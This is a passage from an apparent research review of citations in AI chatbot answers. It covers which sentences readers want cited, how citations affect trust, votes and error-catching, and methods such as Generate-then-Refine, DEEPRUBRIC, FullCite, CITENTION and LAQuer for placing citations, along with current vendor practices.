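| People | | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
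| DeepSeek Chat | 62.7% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Every model except Llama 1B chose the tagged sentences more often than people did. Ando and Harada attribute this to the models' training data, which probably includes many Wikipedia sentences with the tag. That may be right, but editors added the tag to sentences they thought needed a source. The models' choices may match editors' judgments more closely than crowd workers' choices do, which isn't obviously a fault.

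Medical text complicates the comparison too. The published list behind the eight groups contains only one such tag, "medical citation needed", so medical sentences may make up much of the tagged set. Some of the gap could then come from models favouring medical text more strongly than people do.

All the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, but the gap was under one percentage point for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People chose sentences with names 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance, which doesn't support the paper's statement that people typically demand citations for names. Most models tended to choose the sentence without a name.

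### Is 63% agreement poor?

The best model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, but we can't tell from the study how good that is, because nobody knows how often two people would agree with each other. Suppose that, for every pair, 63% of people would choose one sentence and 37% the other. A model could then agree with a randomly chosen person at most 63% of the time, by always picking the more popular sentence. Two people would agree only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). If people split 80 to 20 instead, the same model would agree with them 80% of the time.

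The quality check doesn't settle this, because it only tests whether each person answers consistently. The researchers repeated two items in each batch and kept only work in which both answers stayed the same. Someone answering at random would pass one time in four.

They trained five open models on 1,206 pairs of responses using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair. When tested on 1,288 other pairs, agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B. It fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and 0.2% for Mistral Small, but both drops could be due to chance.

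These are relative changes, so Llama 1B went from about 50% to 56%, still below the untrained Llama 70B. Mistral Large would have gone from about 60% to 65%, higher than any untrained model, so 62.7% was probably not the limit. Ando and Harada also conclude that training reduces the influence of Wikipedia's tags, but they report only agreement for the trained models, not whether those models still choose tagged sentences too often.

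A forced choice ranks sentences by how much they need a citation, but it doesn't show how much need is enough to require one. Even a model that predicted these choices perfectly therefore couldn't use them to decide when to cite. In the Eiffel Tower answer, a reader would probably choose S2, which gives the tower's height and date, over S3, which names the capital of France. The same reader would probably choose S3 over S1, which repeats the question, but neither choice shows whether S3 should have a citation.

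The workers also judged isolated sentences that editors had flagged as flawed, not answers to their own questions. Some may have chosen an unclear sentence because they hoped a source would explain it. A chat system could meet that need by writing more clearly.

### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Researchers can also vary the citations and measure the effect on readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people saw search results relevant to the answer, while others saw unrelated citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

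Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust modestly, and the other four added almost nothing. The statistical tests treat each person's ten ratings as independent, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures only weakly support this. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. A rough calculation from the published spread of ratings gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the 0.13, so the effect of random citations could be zero.

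*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants rated AI-generated search answers on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. References increased both their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, about as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. But the effect on trust was clear for only three of the nine topics, including policies to fight inflation.

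### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes from people using AI search for their own purposes. Each person asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the better one. The researchers analysed about 12,000 votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another:

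chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *βd*)</sup>)

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models, *d* is the standardised difference in some feature of their answers, and *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standardised unit ahead in number of citations therefore has about a 55% chance of winning.

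In about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favoured supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) about equally. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations, and models that retrieve more pages may write better answers. Some "irrelevant" pages covered a related subject or fell slightly short of supporting the claim, and voters would struggle to notice this. The result is still a reason not to treat votes as a measure of good citing.

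The number of citations needed also depends on the type of answer. In *OmniScientist* (2025), answers to scholarly questions scored higher when they had more citations, and the researchers considered five far too few for a literature review. But some answers did well with fewer, carefully chosen works. A reader who asks a simple factual question, such as the height of a tower, presumably doesn't need a long list.

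A preference for more citations matters because the number of citations isn't a good sign of quality. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Pro included citations least often (84.7% of answers) but was third in accuracy (93.7%). GPT-5 included them second most often (97.8%) but was fifth in accuracy (85.0%). In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% didn't work, compared with 10.7 links per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which 4.2% didn't work.

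### How often do readers open a source?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers would have missed clicks on sources they didn't record. They collected the summaries in April, after the browsing, and recorded at most three sources for each.

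People open few sources even when they have a reason to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12% and their hover rate about 22%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but larger experiments also found little clicking. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, told 394 people to find credible information for an essay. Those who could see sources averaged less than one click each across at least four exchanges with a chatbot.

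Clicks understate how much people check sources, because people sometimes read a preview instead of clicking. In that experiment, people clicked least (0.32 times) when they could hover over a citation to see the source's title and a short extract. When the extracts stayed visible beside or below the answer, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times, but some of those times they may have been moving it to another part of the page.

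Ding and colleagues counted any hover that revealed a web address as a check. People checked 9.8% of answers with citations and rated those answers as less trustworthy. This doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people chose when to check, and the researchers theorize that they check when they already have doubts. Trust in later answers didn't fall after a check, even if the citation was random.

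These rates affect whether a citation is worth the reader's attention. In the earlier rough calculation, if one reader in 100 catches the error instead of one in 20, a statement needs about a 1 in 60 chance of being false to justify a citation, up from about 1 in 300. But an average rate is misleading if readers mostly open sources for claims they doubt, because a citation that almost nobody opens can still be valuable to a suspicious reader.

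### Do sources help people catch mistakes?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot. The researchers varied whether each chatbot answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

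In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made people rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, which is what a citation should do. Li and Aral found that even invalid references increase trust, but their study was set up differently. They asked people how much they trusted an answer, and many of their references led nowhere. Kim and colleagues used realistic sources and gave people a question to get right, so people had both a reason to check and something useful to find.

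Readers may also need the interface to highlight inconsistencies, in addition to providing citations. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments with citations that link claims about data to the calculations behind them. The citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate. When the interface also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate than they did without an explanation.

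### Three aims that can conflict

Suppose S2, the sentence about the tower's height and completion date, gives the wrong completion year, 1899, and cites only P1, which gives the height. The table shows what adding one more citation would probably do, based on these studies.

| Added citation | Readers' votes | Readers' trust | Chance of catching the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3, which gives the date as 1889 | Up slightly | Little change unless someone opens it | Higher for readers who open it |
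| P2, which repeats the height | Up slightly | Little change | No higher |
| An irrelevant page | Up slightly | Little change unless someone opens it | No higher, and it may look like support for the date |

Only P3 helps a reader find the mistake, but all three would get about the same votes. A system trained on votes alone would therefore learn little preference for P3. Raising trust is also a poor goal, because more trust is good only when the answer deserves it. In this case, reading the most useful citation lowers trust in the answer.

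Preferences are still useful evidence. The crowd workers' concern about medical claims is reasonable because wrong medical information can cause harm, and a system could use that concern to decide which sentences to check first. But asking people what they want cited can't replace testing whether the citations help them recognise errors.

### Do redundant citations harm readers?

The evidence that too many citations do harm is weak. Ando and Harada write that they can reduce satisfaction, efficiency and the accuracy of decisions. They support this with a 2004 review of information overload in fields such as accounting and marketing, and a 2010 article on cognitive load in education, neither of which tested citations in chatbot answers.

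Ding and colleagues ran the closest test of redundancy, comparing short answers with one citation to short answers with five. The four extra citations brought no clear gain in trust, but no loss either. However, both groups included people who saw random citations, so the comparison doesn't isolate citations that are relevant but redundant. The researchers also didn't measure reading time, understanding or annoyance.

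In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) studied larger numbers of citations. They had 372 people write essays with a chatbot that showed each person about 26 citations over the conversation. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking. With a folded source list, essays scored slightly lower on most measures as citations increased, but only one of the eight results, on avoiding logical fallacies, was statistically significant. With sources in a sidebar next to the text, scores tended to rise with the number of citations. Compared with people who used the folded list, those who had to hover to see a source reported a heavier workload as citations increased.

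These results suggest that the layout matters at least as much as the number of citations. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary that number, which depended on what people asked and how long they continued. They also didn't separate redundant citations from ones that supported new claims.

In the 2025 essay experiment, He and Liu found some evidence that people who saw a short, permanent list of sources reported learning less than people who saw no sources. In the fitted model, this disadvantage disappeared when the list reached about 25 citations.

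Other kinds of links haven't clearly overloaded readers either. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes a small study in which 116 phrases in a research paper were highlighted and linked to its figures. Readers didn't report significantly more mental effort, but further tests couldn't rule out a moderate increase.

Some everyday answers contain far more citations than Ding and colleagues tested. In *Sources of Truth*, the median number of citations per answer was 10 to 12 for each of three products, and answers to questions about medication averaged 44.2. Readers who tolerate five citations may not tolerate 44, though many of the 44 presumably support different claims.

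Redundant citations make extra work for readers who check them. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 47.3% of 203 peer reviewers reported that verifying citations in a text took substantial mental effort. If S2 ends with P1 and P3, a reader who wants to check the date and opens them in random order will open 1.5 pages on average to find it. Adding P2 raises the average to two pages, and with ten citations of which only one gives the date, it would be 5.5. Placing each marker directly after the claim it supports would avoid most of this extra work, even if the system kept every citation.

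## How can a system cite where it helps and stay silent elsewhere?

A developer can influence where citations appear at four points: after the system writes an answer, while training the model, while the model writes, or when a reader asks about a claim. Researchers have tried all four. Each design leaves some sentences uncited for different reasons, and the reader usually can't tell which reason applies.

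### Repairing citations after writing

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, corrected the citations in finished answers without changing the text. They also proposed the lenient versions of recall and precision. Their method, Generate-then-Refine, has three steps:

1. Any model writes an answer with citations.
2. Software splits the answer into statements.
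3. A second model, the refiner, reads the question, the retrieved passages and one statement. It returns the numbers of the passages that the statement should cite. The result can keep a citation, add one or remove one.

To train the refiner, the researchers needed examples of good citations. They started with WebGLM-QA, a collection of answers that GPT-3 had written with citations. They first added and deleted citations at random and trained the refiner to restore the originals. This failed, mainly because the original citations had a recall of only 73.8% and a precision of 69.5%, so the refiner would also learn to restore many mistakes.

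The researchers then removed the citations from each statement, tried every combination of passages, and used an entailment model to check which combinations supported the statement. For S2, the sentence with the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date, three of the seven possible combinations give full support: P1 with P3, P2 with P3, and all three passages together. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose when several combinations gave full support. If they merged them, the refiner would learn to keep P2, which only repeats the height.

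The refiner was a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table shows some of its results under ALCE's measures. Models labelled "trained" were trained on WebGLM-QA, while the others were given only two examples in the prompt.

| Model and test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, WebGLM-QA | 27.9% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 77.3% |
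| Llama 3 8B (trained), WebGLM-QA | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| GLM-4 9B (trained), ASQA | 61.6% | 65.9% | 41.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ELI5 | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.9% | 39.5% |

The refiner was much better at removing bad citations than at adding missing ones. On WebGLM-QA, recall fell by 0.9 to 4.5 points for all six trained models, so the refiner apparently removed some needed citations.

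The problem is clearest on ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations. Unsupported claims only partly explain why recall stayed so low. Even under the lenient measure, which excludes uncited sentences that no passage supports, GPT-3.5's recall was only 26.1% after the repair. The refiner probably left many sentences uncited even though the passages supported them. Lenient precision was 72.3%, so most of the remaining citations were useful.

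An entailment model both created the training examples and scored the results, so the refiner could have learned to get higher scores from that model without improving the citations. To check this, Qian and colleagues scored the answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. Its scores differed considerably from the entailment model's, but the two ranked the answers' citations in broadly the same order. The check covered only two answering models on one dataset.

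When a refiner returns no citations, the result is also ambiguous, because it should return none for both S3, which no passage supports, and S5, which doesn't need a citation.

### Training the model to decide

A model can also learn to place citations as it writes. Ando and Harada trained models on people's choices between sentences, while *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a judge model to reward good citations in research reports.

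For each sentence without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Its instructions list concrete factual claims, numbers, comparisons and attributions as needing a source. They exempt introductions, transitions, restatements of the question, and summaries of claims that already have citations. For a sentence with citations, the judge scores how fully the sources support it (recall) and whether they are relevant (precision). The sentence's score combines the two:

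| Sentence | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim with full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factual claim with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Factual claim with an irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual claim without a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Transition or summary without a source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward for recall alone would teach the model to attach every passage it had found to every factual sentence, because the judge reads the cited passages together and an extra one might complete the support but would rarely reduce it. Precision is supposed to prevent this over-citation, but the formula scores precision once per claim, not once per citation, so S2 could score 1 with or without the duplicate P2.

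The exemption lets an answer score well without citing every sentence. Without it, only S2 in the Eiffel Tower answer would earn credit, and the average would be 0.2. The model would learn to drop introductions and offers of help, or to attach pointless citations to them. With the exemption, S1 and S5 probably score 1 as well. S3, the aside about Paris, still scores 0 because the judge's instructions don't exempt common knowledge. S4's score is unclear, since the instructions require a source for numbers but the paper's description exempts reasoning steps. The average is 0.6 or 0.8, and deleting S3 would raise it to 0.75 or 1.

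The reward gives the model little incentive to show when a claim lacks support. If the model has no source for a factual claim, it scores 0 whether it leaves the claim uncited or cites an irrelevant page. A page that supports just over half of the claim earns 0.67. Citing something is therefore the safest policy, although deleting the claim may be better.

Other parts of the reward also favour more citations. The system earns one bonus for using up to six different sources and another for spreading citations evenly through the report, even if the claims that need them are all in one place. These two bonuses make up at most 2.4% of the total reward, compared with 12% for the sentence scores. The reward does not directly penalise padding the report with exempt sentences.

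The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, cited much better than the original on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature:

| Stage of training | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitating 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| After 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

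OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial report-writing system, scored 77.4% and 43.1% on the same benchmark. The small model did well by comparison, but imitation accounts for about two-thirds of its gain in recall. The researchers didn't test a version without the citation reward, so we can't tell how much the judge's decisions about uncited sentences contributed. Recall also barely changed in the second half of reinforcement learning, although more than a quarter of the possible credit was still missing.

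### Enforcing a format while the model writes

A stricter approach is to control the form of each citation. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. They call their framework FullCite, and it has three versions:

- **Prompting.** The instructions describe the format, and the model may or may not follow it.
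- **Constrained generation.** A program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation, and blocks any next word that doesn't fit. Within a quotation, only words that continue the source text are allowed. If the output still fails, the model starts again, up to three times, with more randomness each time.
- **Matching afterwards.** The model writes freely, and software replaces each inexact quotation with the closest passage in the document that the model named.

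The matching uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the model quotes P1 as "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres high", when the source has "tall". The two versions share six of eight distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.75. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the software restores the source's wording.

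The next table shows how well the quotations matched the correct evidence, as an F1 score out of 100.

| Model and dataset | Prompting | Constrained | Matching afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
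| Gemma 3 12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Both ways of enforcing the format helped in five of the six cases, and correcting quotations afterwards worked slightly better than preventing errors. But about 40% of attempts on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, failed every retry. The system then returned only a statement that it couldn't answer from the documents. The models also cited documents near the start of the prompt more often. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of citations went to the first two.

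### Why do yes-or-no answers lack citations?

Models cited least on yes-or-no questions. They tended to answer directly, and any citations came after one or two unsupported sentences. This happened in all three versions of FullCite, so its rules evidently have more control over what a citation looks like than over when the model writes one.

On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, prompting scored 81.8 for correct answers, compared with 69.5 for matching and 63.9 for constrained generation. These scores measure whether an answer was right, regardless of whether it cited a source. Yeginbergen and colleagues argue that prompting's advantage comes from omitting citations and so doesn't count as better performance. It could equally be that enforcing citations made the answers worse, or that failed retries discarded good ones.

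The omission also depends on the prompt. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave models three examples and asked them to reply with only "yes" or "no" and a paragraph number. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in FullCite, cited the right paragraph for 99.8% of the questions it answered correctly. Their task was easier because it required no quotation, but a model can learn from a short prompt to put a source after a one-word answer.

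### Citing too little when evidence is spread out

Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure, where the answer is wrong and so no citation could support it, from citation failure, where the answer is right but its citations are incomplete. Most tests combine the two.

Their example asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date but cites only the report of the coup, its answer is correct, but its citations are incomplete because they omit the document that names the capital.

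To measure this, they used questions with known answers and known evidence, which was hidden among about 20 documents. They tested 18 models and counted only correct answers. The table gives the average share of the necessary documents that some of these models cited.

| Model | Yes-or-no questions, one document | MuSiQue, two to four documents | NeoQA, mostly two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
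| GPT-5 Mini | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |

Even GPT-5.2 gave incomplete citations for 504 MuSiQue questions, about 30% of those it answered correctly. In these cases it cited one document too few on average, but 89% of the citations it gave were right. Most models were best at citing the document that contained the answer and more often left out documents from earlier steps in the reasoning.

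Some of these omissions may not matter to readers. Someone who already knows that Kinshasa is the capital needs only the source that reports the coup, but the study requires a source for every step, as Liu and colleagues do for every factual statement. However, the models weren't told what the reader knew, and nothing suggests that they left out only familiar facts.

The proposed remedy, CITENTION, combines several signs that a document is relevant:

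1. The model writes its answer and citations as usual, and the system records how probable each citation was.
2. The system measures how much attention the model paid to each document while processing the answer.
3. Two search methods score how well each document matches the question and answer.
4. A formula adds these scores, with weights learned from training questions, and the system cites the *k* documents with the highest totals.

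On MuSiQue, this raised the share of necessary documents cited from 49.1% to 79.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 68.0% to 83.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 76.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B. For the two Qwen models, attention was the most useful signal for finding the document with the answer, while search helped more with the earlier steps.

However, CITENTION always returns *k* documents, and in this test *k* was one more than the correct number. A MuSiQue question needs 2.4 documents on average, so CITENTION returned about 3.4, and at most 71% of its citations could be right. For a yes-or-no question, at least half had to be wrong. A model citing normally could cite fewer documents, which lowered its recall. Because the measure didn't penalise extra citations, some of CITENTION's improvement probably comes from citing more.

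A live system wouldn't know how many documents an answer needs, and a fixed *k* above zero would add citations even to a greeting. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, so outside developers can't use it with models such as GPT-5.2.

### Letting the reader choose

Instead of predicting what a reader will want to check, a system can wait to be asked. In *LAQuer*, the reader highlights some words in a finished answer, and the system looks for their source in two steps:

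1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a sentence that stands alone. If the reader selects "They deserve to know what they are eating", "They" becomes "Consumers".
2. A model copies out the passages that support this sentence. If the copied text isn't in the documents, software looks for a close match, and the model can try up to five more times.

The second step is easier if the answer already has citations, because the model can limit its search to the cited text. The researchers also tried matching the selection to the documents through the model's internal representations, but this worked much worse.

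The test simulated readers' selections instead of collecting them from real users. GPT-4o split the answers into atomic facts, and software matched each fact to words a reader might have selected. Real readers might select vaguer phrases or whole paragraphs.

The next table compares the passages the system selected with all the source documents, for answers and news summaries that had no citations. Lengths exclude common words such as "the", and the last column comes from the researchers' own reading of 20 examples per row.

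| Evidence shown | Average length | Support, according to an entailment model | Support, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: all documents | 4,637 words | 71.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers: selected passages | 38 words | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Summaries: all documents | 1,682 words | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Summaries: selected passages | 32 words | 49.7% | 39.0% |

The system gives a reader much less to check, but the short passages often lack necessary context. In one example, the passages supported several "issues" in a hearing but left out that it concerned the Supreme Court. The researchers judged that, of the facts the documents supported, the selected passages alone failed to support about a third in answers and more than half in summaries. A reader might therefore wrongly conclude that the system had invented a true claim.

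The system can also make the opposite mistake. If the model's attempts all fail, the system falls back on the answer's existing citations or on the entire set of documents. A reader who selects an invented claim could then get a lot of text to search instead of a warning.

A more basic problem is that readers have to know what to doubt. Someone who asked only about the tower's height would probably not select the completion date, even if S2 gave it as 1899. A citation shown by default at least reminds readers that they can check, although few open it. Selection works better for an expert who notices something odd than for a beginner, who is more likely to need help.

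### What current products do

AI companies' instructions for developers leave the choice of what to cite mostly to the model. With Anthropic's Claude models, a developer must turn citations on for all the documents in a request or for none, and can set the size of the passages Claude may cite. Uncited text has no label showing whether it needed no source or Claude found none.

Developers can ask for a citation on every line, as in an Anthropic example where the prompt requests the colours of the grass and the sky with a source for each. Anthropic still advises checking that each value has a citation, because the software doesn't guarantee it. Its instructions also rule out citing images, so a claim based on a chart or a scanned page may have no citation even if Claude read the source correctly.

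When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it described the citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". The current instructions describe them as passages that support each claim. The second description is safer because it doesn't imply that the citations are faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who supply their own documents, relies more on the developer's prompt, which it says should specify when to cite, when not to cite and what to do if support is missing. But its main recommended prompt deals mostly with format and placement. It puts citations at the end of a paragraph, or within the text if the paragraph is long. Another example puts them at the end of each supported sentence, or inside a long sentence that makes several supported claims.

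Under that second example, the model should cite every source that materially supports a claim, so it would cite both P1 and P2 for the Eiffel Tower's height. The duplicate citation is correct under OpenAI's instructions, though a precision measure might count it as a mistake. The guide also recommends citing blocks of text instead of exact lines, which are harder for models to cite.

OpenAI's software adds citations to web search answers by default. Like Google's search with Gemini, it returns the character positions of the text each citation belongs to. Developers can see where the citations are, but not why the rest of the text has none. Google's grounding service labels sentences that need no check, but neither of these formats has such a label.

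### Comparing the designs

No study has tested these designs on the same answers, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each design works and on its published results.

| Design | Extra cost | Risk of missing citations | Risk of redundant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-then-Refine | Training a small model, then a short call for each statement | Considerable, because it adds too few and sometimes removes good ones | Low for irrelevant sources, but duplicates may remain |
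| *DEEPRUBRIC* | About 750 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, but no extra step for each answer | Moderate | Moderate, because duplicates cost the model nothing |
| FullCite | Long quotations and up to three retries | High for yes-or-no questions and later documents | Moderate, because every claim is supposed to have a citation |
| CITENTION | Access to the model's internal values and usually an extra pass through the text | Low when the quota is large enough | High, because it always fills the quota |
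| *LAQuer* | At least two model calls for each selection | High for claims that nobody selects | Low, because readers see only what they request |

Developers can also combine these designs. A refiner can work on answers from any model, including one trained to cite, and developers can keep selection available for claims that still have no citation. If the refiner checked the height and date in S2 separately, it would find no passage that supports 1899. The system could then warn the reader about the date without waiting for someone to select it.
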